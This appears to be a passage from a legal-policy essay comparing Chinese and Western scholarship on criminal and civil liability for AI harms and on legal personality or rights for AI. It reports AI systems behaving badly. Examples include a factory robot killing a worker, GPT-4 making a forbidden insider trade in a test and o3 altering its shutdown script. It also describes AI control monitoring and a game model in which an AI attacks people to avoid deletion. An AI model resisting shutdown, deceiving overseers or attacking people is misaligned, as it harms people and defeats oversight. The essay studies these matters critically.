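Liu Xianquan's strong AI and the system that worries alignment researchers both act in ways their designers did not intend, may resist correction and could do great harm. Liu's machine is dangerous because it has acquired a will, whereas the alignment argument requires only that a system has learned the wrong goal and is capable enough to pursue it. The argument from instrumental convergence does not require the system to feel anything, want power for its own sake or know that it exists.

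In an example from Hallevy that Kingston repeats, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory identified a worker as a threat to its mission, calculated that the quickest way to remove the threat was to push him into a nearby machine, did so, and went back to work. Hallevy uses the case to illustrate the model in which the robot's programmers or users may be held responsible, which does not require the robot to have a guilty mind. Whether or not the accident happened this way, the story describes a misaligned system, because the robot pursued its goal at a man's expense and its designers had not made it give enough weight to his life.

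Denying machine consciousness is therefore a good answer to Liu Xianquan, but it doesn't address the alignment argument, though Ye thinks it answers both. He notes the view that a mind could make decisions and solve problems better than people without knowing what it was doing. He rejects this view because the founders of AI wanted to build a machine that thinks as people do, and leaving out consciousness would mean giving up that ambition. This may be a good reason not to call such a machine strong AI, but changing the name wouldn't make it safer. Ye also concludes that AI can never dominate people, partly because it will have no will to conquer and no interests of its own, but Russell's coffee robot has neither and still has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

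Some Chinese writers on AI risk make arguments that depend little, or not at all, on machines being conscious. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), attributes much of the danger to capability that exceeds judgement. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), a 2021 paper by the engineer Huang Tiejun and his co-authors, lists uncontrollable consciousness among the dangers, along with models that nobody can explain and unreliable software and hardware. But it proposes assessing a system by its capability, motivation and behaviour, limiting its basic values and selecting its motives. An engineer could attempt all of this without deciding whether the system was conscious.

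The two approaches also disagree about how hard prevention is. Liu Xianquan says that the most direct and effective way to make a robot follow human ethics is to write those ethics into its program. Alignment researchers consider this difficult because the objective may be misspecified, or the system may learn a different goal from the one intended (goal misgeneralisation). A model may also break a rule it knows, as GPT-4 did when it made an insider trade in Apollo Research's test. A criminal lawyer would ask whether GPT-4 understood that the trade was wrong, while an alignment researcher would ask what in its training led to the trade and whether the next version would do it again.

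Two of the critics' claims would weaken the alignment argument if true. The first is Ye's claim that AI works only in single domains. A machine that understood only Go could not plan how to evade the people who run it, but current systems are not limited to single domains. The second is that people will always be able to control AI. Feng and Li build this into their description of AI, and Ye says that people will always have a means of making it obey. They base this assertion on the nature of tools and of human beings. But whether it holds for a particular system depends on how that system behaves when someone tries to stop it, and tests can provide evidence about that without anyone first deciding whether the system has a mind.

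## Which humans answer for harm an AI causes

Chinese criminal lawyers who reject the idea that a machine can be guilty still have to decide whom to punish when an AI kills someone. Intentional crimes are the easy case, because a person who uses a robot to rob a bank is guilty of the robbery regardless of the robot's legal status. Most of the writing is therefore about negligence, where nobody intended the harm but somebody may have been careless.

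### Negligence and two self-driving cars

A court can convict someone of negligence only if it finds that he breached a duty of care, could have foreseen and avoided the result, and caused it by his breach. In *过失犯的结果回避可能性* ("The Avoidability of Results in Negligence Offences"), Yang Xufeng (2023) calls foreseeability and avoidability the two pillars of modern negligence theory. The older theory treated negligence as a state of mind, so it relied mainly on foreseeability. Under the newer theory, a person who did what he should to avoid the result is not negligent, even if he could foresee it. The precaution he failed to take must also have been one that could have prevented the result. If a speeding driver would have killed the pedestrian even at the legal speed, criminal law does not treat the speeding as the cause of the death.

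The Taiwanese jurist Chang Li-ching (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑法への挑戦と対応* ("Challenges to Criminal Law in the Age of AI and Responses to Them"), uses two examples to show how automation complicates the question of who answers for harm. In both, a car is travelling at 40 km/h when two small children run into the road from the left, and the car swerves right and kills a motorcyclist.

The driver of a partly automated car must be ready to take over. If the car signals him to do so and he reacts too late because he isn't watching the road, he may be guilty of negligently causing death. In another case, the car drives itself entirely, and its owner is resting with his eyes closed when the software turns right to limit the number of victims. Chang thinks this owner is not negligent, because he could not foresee the situation when he started the car and could do nothing about it when it arose.

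That leaves the manufacturer. If programmers wrote a rule telling the car to swerve towards the smaller number of people, a court can examine the rule. But if the car learned to drive from millions of examples, perhaps no engineer chose the swerve or could have predicted it. The owner did nothing wrong and the car cannot be guilty, so there may be no one to hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap*.

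### Robot criminal law or narrower negligence

In *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* ("The Direction of Criminal Attribution in the Age of AI"), Chu Chencheng (2018) of Anhui University uses a case from the German jurist Jan Joerden to examine the gap in criminal responsibility. A man is driving beside the Rhine in thick fog when his navigation system tells him to turn right, where there is a ferry but no bridge. He obeys, drives into the river without braking, and drowns with his passenger.

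If the navigation system is an ordinary device, its maker may be guilty. He could have foreseen that a wrong instruction in fog might kill someone, and he could have programmed the system to make drivers stop at the water. If the system has since changed its behaviour by learning, it is much harder to show that the maker could have foreseen this instruction.

Chu compares two German responses. One is from Eric Hilgendorf, who defends the possibility of a "robot criminal law". He argues that action and guilt are legal concepts, that their definitions can be more or less useful but not true or false, and that legislators have already stretched them to cover companies. He adds that even human free will may be a fiction that the law adopts for practical reasons. Since robots own nothing, their users could insure them or pay into an account to compensate victims. Hilgendorf does not yet see a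 practical need to punish robots.

Chu sees one attraction in this. Victims would be paid, and engineers would bear the cost without getting a criminal record, so fear of prison would not hold back innovation. But he sides with the critics, partly for reasons also raised in the dispute over the strong AI theory. He adds that if a robot is enough of a person to be punished, forcibly reprogramming it resembles a lobotomy, which modern criminal law would not allow.

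Joerden rejects robot criminal law because he thinks guilt is meaningless without freedom. His side would adapt the ordinary rules on negligence, but Chu finds problems with almost every element:

- **Duty of care.** Robot engineers have few standards to follow except private ones, such as those of the German body DIN. Under a DIN standard, people who work beside robots must put up with injuries that do not bleed, but an injury in criminal law need not involve blood.
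- **Foreseeability.** Anyone can foresee that a robot might hurt somebody somehow, and hardly anyone can foresee the particular accident. If vague foresight is enough, almost every developer is a potential criminal. If courts demand specific foresight, almost none is.
- **Several possible culprits.** The programmer, the seller and the user who trained the robot may each rely on the others to act lawfully. A court may be unable to prove that any of them was at fault.

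Chu considers it self-defeating to close the gap by making the user answer for everything. The user of a self-driving lorry would have to watch the road on a long journey as carefully as if he were driving, which would leave little point in having one. Citing the German jurist Susanne Beck, Chu would rather have society tolerate the gap, narrow negligence and keep criminal law as a last resort. In his view, if society accepts a risk in return for its benefits, as it does with cars and nuclear power, creating that risk should not be a crime. *自动汽车程序设计中解决"电车难题"的刑法正当性*, his article on how to program self-driving cars for unavoidable collisions, adds the condition that the programmers must have met a statutory duty of best efforts.

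By 2024, companies were running driverless taxis in Wuhan, Beijing and other Chinese cities. Wei Chao (2024) of Soochow University argues in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* ("Criminal Attribution for Traffic Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars") that manufacturers cannot use an opaque algorithm as an excuse. In his view, a manufacturer that breaches its duty of care in designing a car creates a risk that the law does not permit, which is enough for negligence even if the manufacturer did not foresee the exact course of events. He agrees with Chu that users are not liable.

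Wei is more convincing on foreseeability. Not knowing who will fall or when does not excuse a builder who leaves out a guard rail. But under Wei's argument, a court still has to decide which designs breach the duty of care. This is difficult because two competent teams can train different driving systems that both sometimes fail, so someone has to write down what a careful developer does.

### Judging the company by its precautions

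Yu Chong proposes that AI developers write and adopt their own criminal compliance programmes (刑事合规计划), internal systems for preventing, detecting and reporting crimes. Courts would consider these programmes when deciding on guilt and punishment. Under such a programme, a company would analyse the risks of its product, make senior managers responsible, employ independent compliance staff, train its employees and let them report problems anonymously.

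For AI, Yu adds checks on training data, an internal algorithm committee, and ethical review and testing before release. After release, developers would monitor the system, correct faulty code, and keep records that let investigators trace a decision. He cites a British code for testing automated cars and a German traffic law, both of which call for data recorders.

Under this proposal, a company might be guilty by omission if it knew of unlawful conduct, could have prevented the harm and did nothing. A company that had carried out an effective programme could receive a lighter sentence or escape conviction. If managers ignored the programme and the company was not at fault, prosecutors would charge the managers. The proposal is practical because a judge can read test reports and minutes of meetings.

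Companies may produce documents for the judge and change little else. Yu requires that the programme actually operate, but checking this takes technical skill. He also excludes risks that people cannot control, including those that developers cannot explain. He would keep this exception small by legally requiring algorithms to be explainable. But engineers still cannot fully explain how large neural networks reach their decisions, so the exception could cover the most capable systems, where precautions matter most.

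### The producer's duties after the sale

In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Defective AI Products"), Huang Chenchen (2020) separates what a producer does before the sale from what it does afterwards. Before the sale, the main offence is knowingly making goods that fail national or industry safety standards. Outside fields such as cars and aviation, hardly any such standards existed for AI. Prosecutors could instead charge producers with making shoddy goods, but the penalties for that offence depend on the value of sales rather than how many people were hurt.

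Causation is also difficult to prove when nobody knows how the software reached its decision. Huang borrows a theory that Japanese scholars developed for pollution and food-safety cases, under which statistics can link a substance to a disease before doctors understand the mechanism. Huang's example is the fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, which Liu Renwen also cites. If the system very often misses objects that resemble their background, as it missed the lorry in that crash, a court could accept that this defect caused the death without working out how the software made its decision.

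This works for failures that engineers can reproduce. If a system does something dangerous once in a million runs and never again, engineers cannot usefully measure how often it happens. Huang also describes the theory as punishing where suspicion is high, which is an uncomfortable principle for a criminal court.

The more original part of Huang's argument concerns the period after the sale. The maker of a kettle can then do little more than issue a warning or a recall, but the maker of a self-driving car usually still runs a server that communicates with the car. Huang argues that this continuing control creates a legal duty. A producer that learns of a dangerous defect must remotely disable the system and, where possible, repair it. If it delays, it is responsible for the additional harm. After the Florida crash, Tesla sent an improved system to its cars. Huang would also require producers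 to install updates when the technology improves, even when nobody has found a defect.

Three circumstances would excuse the producer:

- Nobody could have discovered the defect with the technology of the time. Once the producer is able to discover it, it must act to prevent further harm.
- Someone else created the danger, for example an owner who altered the software or a hacker who broke in. The producer remains liable if it neglected security.
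- The user ignored a warning, for example by unlocking a system that the producer had disabled.

If a car's warning signal fails but the driver was also asleep, Huang would reduce the producer's liability without removing it.

The duty to disable fits cars and surgical robots better than it fits much current AI. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese companies do, cannot switch off the copies. Since Huang derives the duty from control, a company could escape it by giving up control, even though this may increase the danger. A court would then have to consider whether publishing the model was negligent.

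### Newer Chinese work: hidden risks and AI agents

Chu (2018) described a choice between specific foresight and vague foresight. In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zhou Guangquan, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, proposes a middle standard. He would require developers to foresee a low degree of danger, which is less definite than a particular accident but more than a feeling of unease. The main question would then be whether they controlled the risk. They would have to gather information about what might go wrong and build in reasonable measures against it, given the technology of the time. Zhou keeps permitted risk and mutual reliance as limits on punishment.

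Under Zhou's standard, the developer's best excuse, that nobody predicted the AI's decision, would no longer be enough, because the court would ask whether the developer had looked for such problems. Researchers have published many examples of systems that exploit a badly chosen reward or deceive their supervisors. A developer who ignored that research would find it hard to claim that a similar failure was unforeseeable.

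Other work is more protective of manufacturers. Under the approach in *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving*, a court uses hindsight to establish what the defect was, but considers only what was known earlier when deciding whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it. The article favours narrowing the manufacturer's criminal liability if the driver was also careless.

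An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may commit a crime to fulfil a user's lawful order. Wu (2025), in *The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes*, suggests treating an AI as an acting subject (行为主体) that cannot be criminally responsible. The court would recognise the agent's conduct as an act, then use the rules on participation in crime to work out what each person behind it should answer for.

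Suppose a user tells an agent to collect a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. When an accomplice goes further than the others agreed, Chinese law generally does not punish the others for the excess. If courts applied this rule to the agent, the user might go free, leaving nobody to convict. Wu Yisen wants the people behind the AI to bear substitute liability for it, but this is hard to reconcile with the principle that people are punished only for their own fault. The theory describes what happened more clearly than one that calls the agent a tool, but the court still needs something like Zhou's duties to show that a person was at fault.

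Civil law could compensate victims even if nobody is guilty of a crime, but compensation is not automatic either. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS) reports a Chinese court ruling that an AI application's promise of compensation did not bind the company that provided the application. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (2026) proposes requiring disclosure of evidence to make it easier to sue. Under Wu's proposal, providers would not automatically escape liability just because a user's conduct led directly to the harm, though non-commercial, fully open-source systems could be exempt. If such rules worked, Chu's case for leaving some harm outside criminal law would be stronger.

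### Crimes through AI agents in Western law

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines, mainly under English law, AI agents that hire people through online job platforms. In one example, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and hold meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the hired workers may think everything is legal.

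English courts have long dealt with people who unknowingly help commit a crime. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, handed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder, but she was not. Under this rule, the blame falls on whoever made the plan, but in the pyramid scheme the planner is a piece of software.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer or the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of these twenty outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI itself, which he does not think the law should punish. The gap that matters is a scenario with no person to blame, and the pyramid scheme may well be one.

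The responsibility gap could widen when agents from different companies interact. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes how two agents might together distort prices in an online market although nobody programmed them to. Each developer could have tested its own agent carefully and found nothing wrong.

Krook therefore proposes strict liability for developers whose systems create risks for society as a whole, and for users and hired workers who take risks that are common knowledge. He compares developers to chemical manufacturers, whom English law can punish for pollution without proof of fault. He also considers a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable if it escapes and harms someone.

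The argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a reason to take care even when nobody can reconstruct what their engineers knew, and that it puts the burden on those who profit. But even a careful company may be unable to comply. Krook concedes that after twenty years of research, developers still cannot stop every user who tries to get around a model's safeguards. If no available precaution would have prevented the crime, a conviction punishes the company for releasing the product at all. Legislators may want that for some products, but if they used a licence or a ban instead, companies would know the rule before anyone was hurt.

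In China, where criminal law requires fault, Zhou's duties to search for risks and design against them would achieve part of the same result.

In other respects, the Chinese and Western proposals are close, and a writer's profession seems to explain their position better than their country does. Krook favours an Australian doctrine under which a company's systems and policies can show its state of mind, so that poor testing may amount to recklessness. Yu's compliance programmes rest on the same idea, though they also give the company a defence. Krook doubts that requiring human approval will solve the problem, because an agent makes hundreds of decisions and its supervisor comes to trust it. Chu has the same doubt about the person watching the automated lorry.

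### Audit trails, tests and off-switches

Alignment researchers also want developers to keep records, test their systems and be able to stop them. But they want these measures to prevent harm, while a criminal court usually acts after harm has happened.

Records can help investigators explain an accident, but they don't prevent it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators learned from the car's data that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had kept changing its classification of her. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had not designed the system but was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

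To prevent harm, someone has to check what an AI system does while there is still time to intervene. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, studied this with a coding task, supposing that GPT-4 might deliberately hide flaws in the programs it wrote. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated how suspicious each program was, and people could then inspect the most suspicious ones. They measured how often this method would catch the flaws.

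Testing can also serve both purposes badly. A company that hopes to use its test results in court wants the system to pass, whereas an alignment researcher wants to find out how it fails. Good performance can hide a failure, as it did with the CoinRun program, which did well throughout training while learning the wrong goal. If judges reward good results without asking how hard the tests were, companies have a reason to choose easy ones.

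Huang's duty to disable a system is meant for a company that can stop the system but hesitates. Alignment researchers also worry that the system may interfere with the shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, another American group, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes altered the script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. A legal duty to have an off-switch should therefore include a duty to test the switch on the system that will be running, when shutting down would keep it from finishing its task.

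### Punishment and concealment

Fear of punishment can discourage developers from looking for defects, even though it should make them more careful. Under Huang's rules, a producer must act once it knows of a defect and is excused if nobody could have found it. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to run some tests. Zhou's duty to gather information reduces this temptation because a company could no longer benefit from failing to look. Strict liability also reduces it, since guilt would not depend on what the company knew.

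Neither rule stops a company from hiding what it finds. Huang reports that Tesla did not publish its raw data or its improvements after the Florida crash. After an accident involving one of its cars in 2016, Google announced only that it had updated the software. Both companies had trade secrets to protect, so fear of prosecution was not necessarily why they withheld the details. Huang leaves open whether the law should make producers share such data.

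In a more serious case, in San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. One case cannot show how common concealment is, and Cruise also risked losing its operating permits. But the car's recording of the event did not help regulators until they saw all of it.

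Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" if it is the only way to govern the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan argues that society depends on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models, so it should not make discovery costly for them. Instead, government bodies or neutral experts should check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing these risks properly.

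Aviation offers a partial model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers. If workers promptly report an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, but it does not do so for crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report near misses that prosecutors would otherwise seldom hear about. Yu includes self-reporting in his compliance programmes, and a court could give self-reporting more weight than the length of the company's rulebook.

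Punishment is most likely to improve safety if developers have more to fear from hiding a defect, or refusing to look for one, than from finding and reporting it. For that, developers must face a real chance of being caught. Inspectors would need access to the original logs and the power to run their own tests, because a company that writes the only account of an accident can leave out evidence of its own fault.

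## Legal personality for AI systems

Because a victim who cannot show that anyone was at fault still wants compensation, civil lawyers have considered treating the AI system itself as a defendant. The system could pay only if it owned something, which would require the law to treat it as a person. Legal personality is the status of holding rights and duties. People have it from birth, and legislators gave it to companies because they found it useful, so a company can sign a lease, sue a supplier and go bankrupt in its own name.

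Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, the law usually looks for a subject behind it, such as a dog's owner or a car's maker. This search can fail when the object is an unpredictable AI system, which leaves the responsibility gap.

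The question arises over contracts and ownership as well as harm, because software can buy supplies for a factory or write songs that somebody may want to own. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Qualification of AI as a Civil Subject"), lists some early official steps. Japan entered Paro, a robot that keeps old people company, in a household register with its inventor as its father, and American regulators told Google that they could regard its self-driving system as the "driver". These are weak precedents, since software can be the "driver" under vehicle rules without being able to own money or defend a lawsuit.

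### An insured robot

Shi, a law professor at Hainan University, argues that a legislature could in principle make an AI a person in civil law. Opponents had argued that a machine has no human body or brain, that it may have intellect but lacks feeling and spirit, and that putting it beside people would degrade them. Shi replies that the law does not require these qualities. Young children are legal persons before they can manage their own affairs. Companies are legal persons too, and nobody feels degraded by them even though they remain tools for making money. Shi thinks legislators recognise a new kind of person when society needs one, which might happen for robots once they had widely taken over transactions that people now carry out.

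Companies are a better comparison than babies. A baby's legal status shows that a legal person need not be intelligent, but it gives no reason to include machines, because the law protects babies for being human.

Shi's robot would have limited personality and would still belong to someone. Compulsory liability insurance would serve as its first assets, much as founders' capital does for a new company. Its owner would hold its earnings and could spend them. If the robot injured someone, compensation would come first from the insurance and then from those earnings. The owner could then insure it again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil life, and an owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

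Suppose a delivery robot has insurance cover of 1 million yuan, its owner holds 200,000 yuan of the robot's earnings, and the robot causes injuries that cost 1.5 million. The victim receives 1.2 million. Shi's outline makes the owner jointly liable only when the robot is uninsured, so unless some other rule applies, the victim bears the remaining 300,000. The owner was also free to spend the earnings before the accident, so the victim may receive only 1 million. Company law restricts shareholders from taking assets out of a company in this way, and Shi's proposal would need similar rules.

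Shi does not think giving AI systems legal personality is urgent, because existing law can deal with the two problems lawyers mention most. A court can treat a song written by software as the work of the person who used the software. Product liability and compulsory insurance can cover injuries from self-driving cars, and Shi apparently found no scholar who proposed personality as the answer to such injuries. The choice therefore depends on whether personality would serve people better than the alternatives. Shi would also confine legal research to weak AI and, like Liu Yanhong, sees no point in writing rules for a superintelligence.

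### Companies, chimpanzees and robots

Feng Jie, a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, reaches the opposite conclusion on personality in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Status of AI as a Legal Subject"), published in the journal *Oriental Law* in 2019. Feng sets two conditions for being a legal person. The candidate must have a will, meaning that it can understand rights and duties and adjust its conduct to them, and legislators must have a good reason to give it the status. Slaves met the first condition, but the law of the time denied them personality.

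Companies meet both conditions. When a director signs a contract under the company's articles of association, the law attributes the signature to the company, so the director's will counts as the company's. Legislators also have a good reason to grant companies legal personality, because separating a company's money from its investors' money lets investors know how much they can lose and creditors know which assets they can claim.

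In Feng Jie's view, chimpanzees meet neither condition, although they recognise themselves in mirrors and comfort one another. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for stealing a banana, the chimpanzee learns that stealing leads to pain, but not that stealing is wrong. Feng Jie also cites a New York court that in 2015 refused to order the release of two chimpanzees, partly because they could not bear legal duties.

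Feng Jie argues that, as a candidate for legal personality, even strong AI is closer to a chimpanzee than to a company. A robot may find regularities in thousands of judgments without understanding what a rule is, and unlike a company, it has no director whose will could be attributed to it.

Both halves of this argument about will are open to doubt. Current language models can explain the difference between what a person may do and what a person can get away with. They may not understand it as people do, but a court would struggle to tell. Present law gives robots no equivalent of a company's directors, but a statute could appoint a human representative for a robot, just as parents act for a baby.

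Feng Jie's argument about legislators' reasons is stronger. The owner, maker or user of a robot can compensate a victim in three obvious ways: by paying directly, setting up a compensation fund, or buying compulsory insurance. None of these requires the robot to be a legal person. Legal personality could also do harm. Feng Jie imagines a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the pet's "own" property. When the pet bites a passer-by, the owner offers only that sum, because the pet is a legal person and is liable for its own acts.

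Feng Jie concludes that people are always responsible for what robots do, but makes a passing exception for a robot that could itself profit from its actions. Feng Jie and Shi differ less on how to compensate victims than this conclusion suggests, since both rely on insurance and think existing types of rule are sufficient.

### AI systems as victims

Criminal lawyers who discuss AI mostly ask whether it could be an offender, but Jia Jian, an associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, asks whether it could be a victim. *被害者視角：刑法何以保護人工智能體？* ("The Victim's Perspective: How Does Criminal Law Protect AI?", 2021) begins with the television series *Westworld*, in which tourists rape and kill lifelike robots for fun until the robots rebel.

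For the present, Jia proposes offences that protect social order, which would not require anyone to decide whether a robot is a person. The government would first issue a regulation forbidding people to dismember robots without good cause or interfere unlawfully with their work. The Criminal Law would then punish serious violations. For example, someone who wiped the memory of a robot that had recorded a crime would be guilty of disrupting justice.

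Jia also appeals to human feelings. In one American military test, a robot cleared mines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. Jia fears that people who are allowed to abuse such machines freely will become more willing to hurt one another. The colonel's pity for the machine doesn't show that abusing one makes people more violent.

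Later, once the law recognised robots as persons, it would protect them for their own sake. Destroying one would resemble killing a person more than damaging property. Prosecutors or people close to the robot could claim compensation on its behalf, including the cost of repairs. Its owner or manager would hold the money for it.

Jia argues for this second stage on the grounds that robots have interests of their own, benefit others and could bear responsibility. The interests include continuing to exist, having some freedom of choice and keeping data. But Jia derives them largely from what robots need to function, and a car needs oil without having an interest in it. Jia also compares robots with slaves, whose owners saw no benefit in freeing them. This is a fair reply to critics who would grant rights only where they benefit the people in charge, but it does not show that robots are like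 slaves, who plainly suffered.

Protecting robots' freedom of action could also make them harder to stop. A producer who remotely disables a dangerous robot interferes with that freedom. Jia's wording leaves room for lawful interference, but a statute would have to explicitly permit emergency shutdowns.

### Rights as a reason not to fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, propose giving AI systems rights to make people safer. They consider an AI that has goals people do not share, can predict how people will react, and has some chance of defeating them. The AI need not be conscious. Under present law, it belongs to a company, which may delete or retrain it at will and can expect the state's help if the AI resists. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. People can foresee this, so they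 also have a reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein express the situation in invented units of value. The first number in each cell is what the AI gets, and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, people and the AI each choose whether to attack or stay peaceful. People can attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, among other ways, while the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack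 and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

Threats of punishment do not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose. This is a further problem for Liu Xianquan, who makes deletion the heaviest penalty for a guilty AI.

A right not to be deleted helps only under some assumptions. In the model, people who exploit an obedient AI then get 3,500 instead of 5,000, and the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing, so it does better by obeying than by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, and the AI would then do better to attack. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that reduced their payoff so much. The protections Jia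 proposes are largely of this kind, so they might not make anyone safer, even if robots deserved them.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 units from each exchange if courts enforce the bargain. A successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade, while peaceful trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001. Patient AIs and patient people therefore both do better by keeping the peace.

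Humans and an AI system could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, but the AI would need property rights to keep what it earned and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it. Without these rights, people could take its earnings or force it to accept bad terms.

The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to 3,000 units, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. That limit is easy to meet if exchanges are daily, since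 it amounts to about 20 per cent a year, but hardly anyone is patient enough to meet it if exchanges are yearly. These figures are illustrative, but in general the gains from trade must be large and frequent relative to the gain from attacking.

Trade also depends on trust. Even when trade is available, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so both sides may still attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

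People must also have something to sell. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better. But Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

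The most obvious objection is that property would give a misaligned AI money and computing power, which it would seek anyway according to the instrumental convergence argument. Salib and Goldstein answer that the AI's strength matters less than whether war would yield more than peace. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But if the AI's chance rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from war and would refuse any peace that gave it less, so trade might prevent a war and still leave people with little.

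Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), a shorter account of their proposal, adds that an AI with wealth has something to lose, so the law could ban it from buying weapons and enforce the ban with penalties.

### Two kinds of legal person

Shi and Feng Jie treat legal personality mainly as a way to decide who pays after an accident, while Salib and Goldstein want it to change what the AI does beforehand. Shi would let the owner spend the robot's earnings. That may be acceptable if insurance pays the victims, but it would defeat Salib and Goldstein's purpose, because an AI gains nothing from trade if its owner can take everything.

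The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons" was also about compensating for the damage that robots cause, so the contrast is not simply between China and the West. A better explanation is that Shi and Feng Jie have in mind machines that people can still own and switch off, while Salib and Goldstein are concerned with machines that might resist.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons the law creates from persons it recognises, which helps to sort these proposals. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, to organise relations between people, and it can abolish them. It merely recognises human beings, who exist before any registration and whose rights rest on facts about their nature. Alexander and colleagues call this recognition "legal identity", a United Nations term, and it brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. They test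 both options for AI by asking whether the law would remain coherent. If people wanted to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, for example, the law could not easily keep treating those robots as objects.

Shi treats the robot as a fictional person, which people can own as shareholders own a company, with no suggestion of slavery. Jia's second stage is closer to legal identity, because the law would protect the robot for its own sake. But Jia still gives the robot an owner or manager, which is hard to reconcile with freedom from slavery.

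Salib and Goldstein model legal personality for AI on companies, but the AI they describe fits that category badly because it would have a company's rights without human decision-makers. Ye Liangfang's objection to punishing machines as if they were companies also applies here for that reason.

### Would personality shield companies?

The main practical objection to legal personality is that a company could put a dangerous system on the market, give it a little money and tell victims to sue the system. Feng Jie illustrates this with the example of a pet owner.

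Shi's proposal is vulnerable to this. Compulsory insurance guarantees victims some compensation, but a company whose robot is insured for 1 million yuan may have little reason to prevent an accident that would cost 50 million. The insurer also has little reason to worry about the 49 million it doesn't cover. Legislators could largely remove the liability shield by keeping the maker fully liable for defects. But that would also remove most of the reason for making the robot a legal person, because insurance and product liability would already protect victims.

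Salib and Goldstein's proposal is less useful to a company that wants to avoid liability, since the company would have to give up control of the AI and its earnings. The company could still profit by selling computing time to an AI that had few assets and took large risks. Such an AI would also have little to lose, which would weaken the deterrence that the proposal depends on. But the proposal does not require the law to release the developer from liability. Salib and Goldstein welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, although they expect these laws to be insufficient by themselves once systems act without human oversight.

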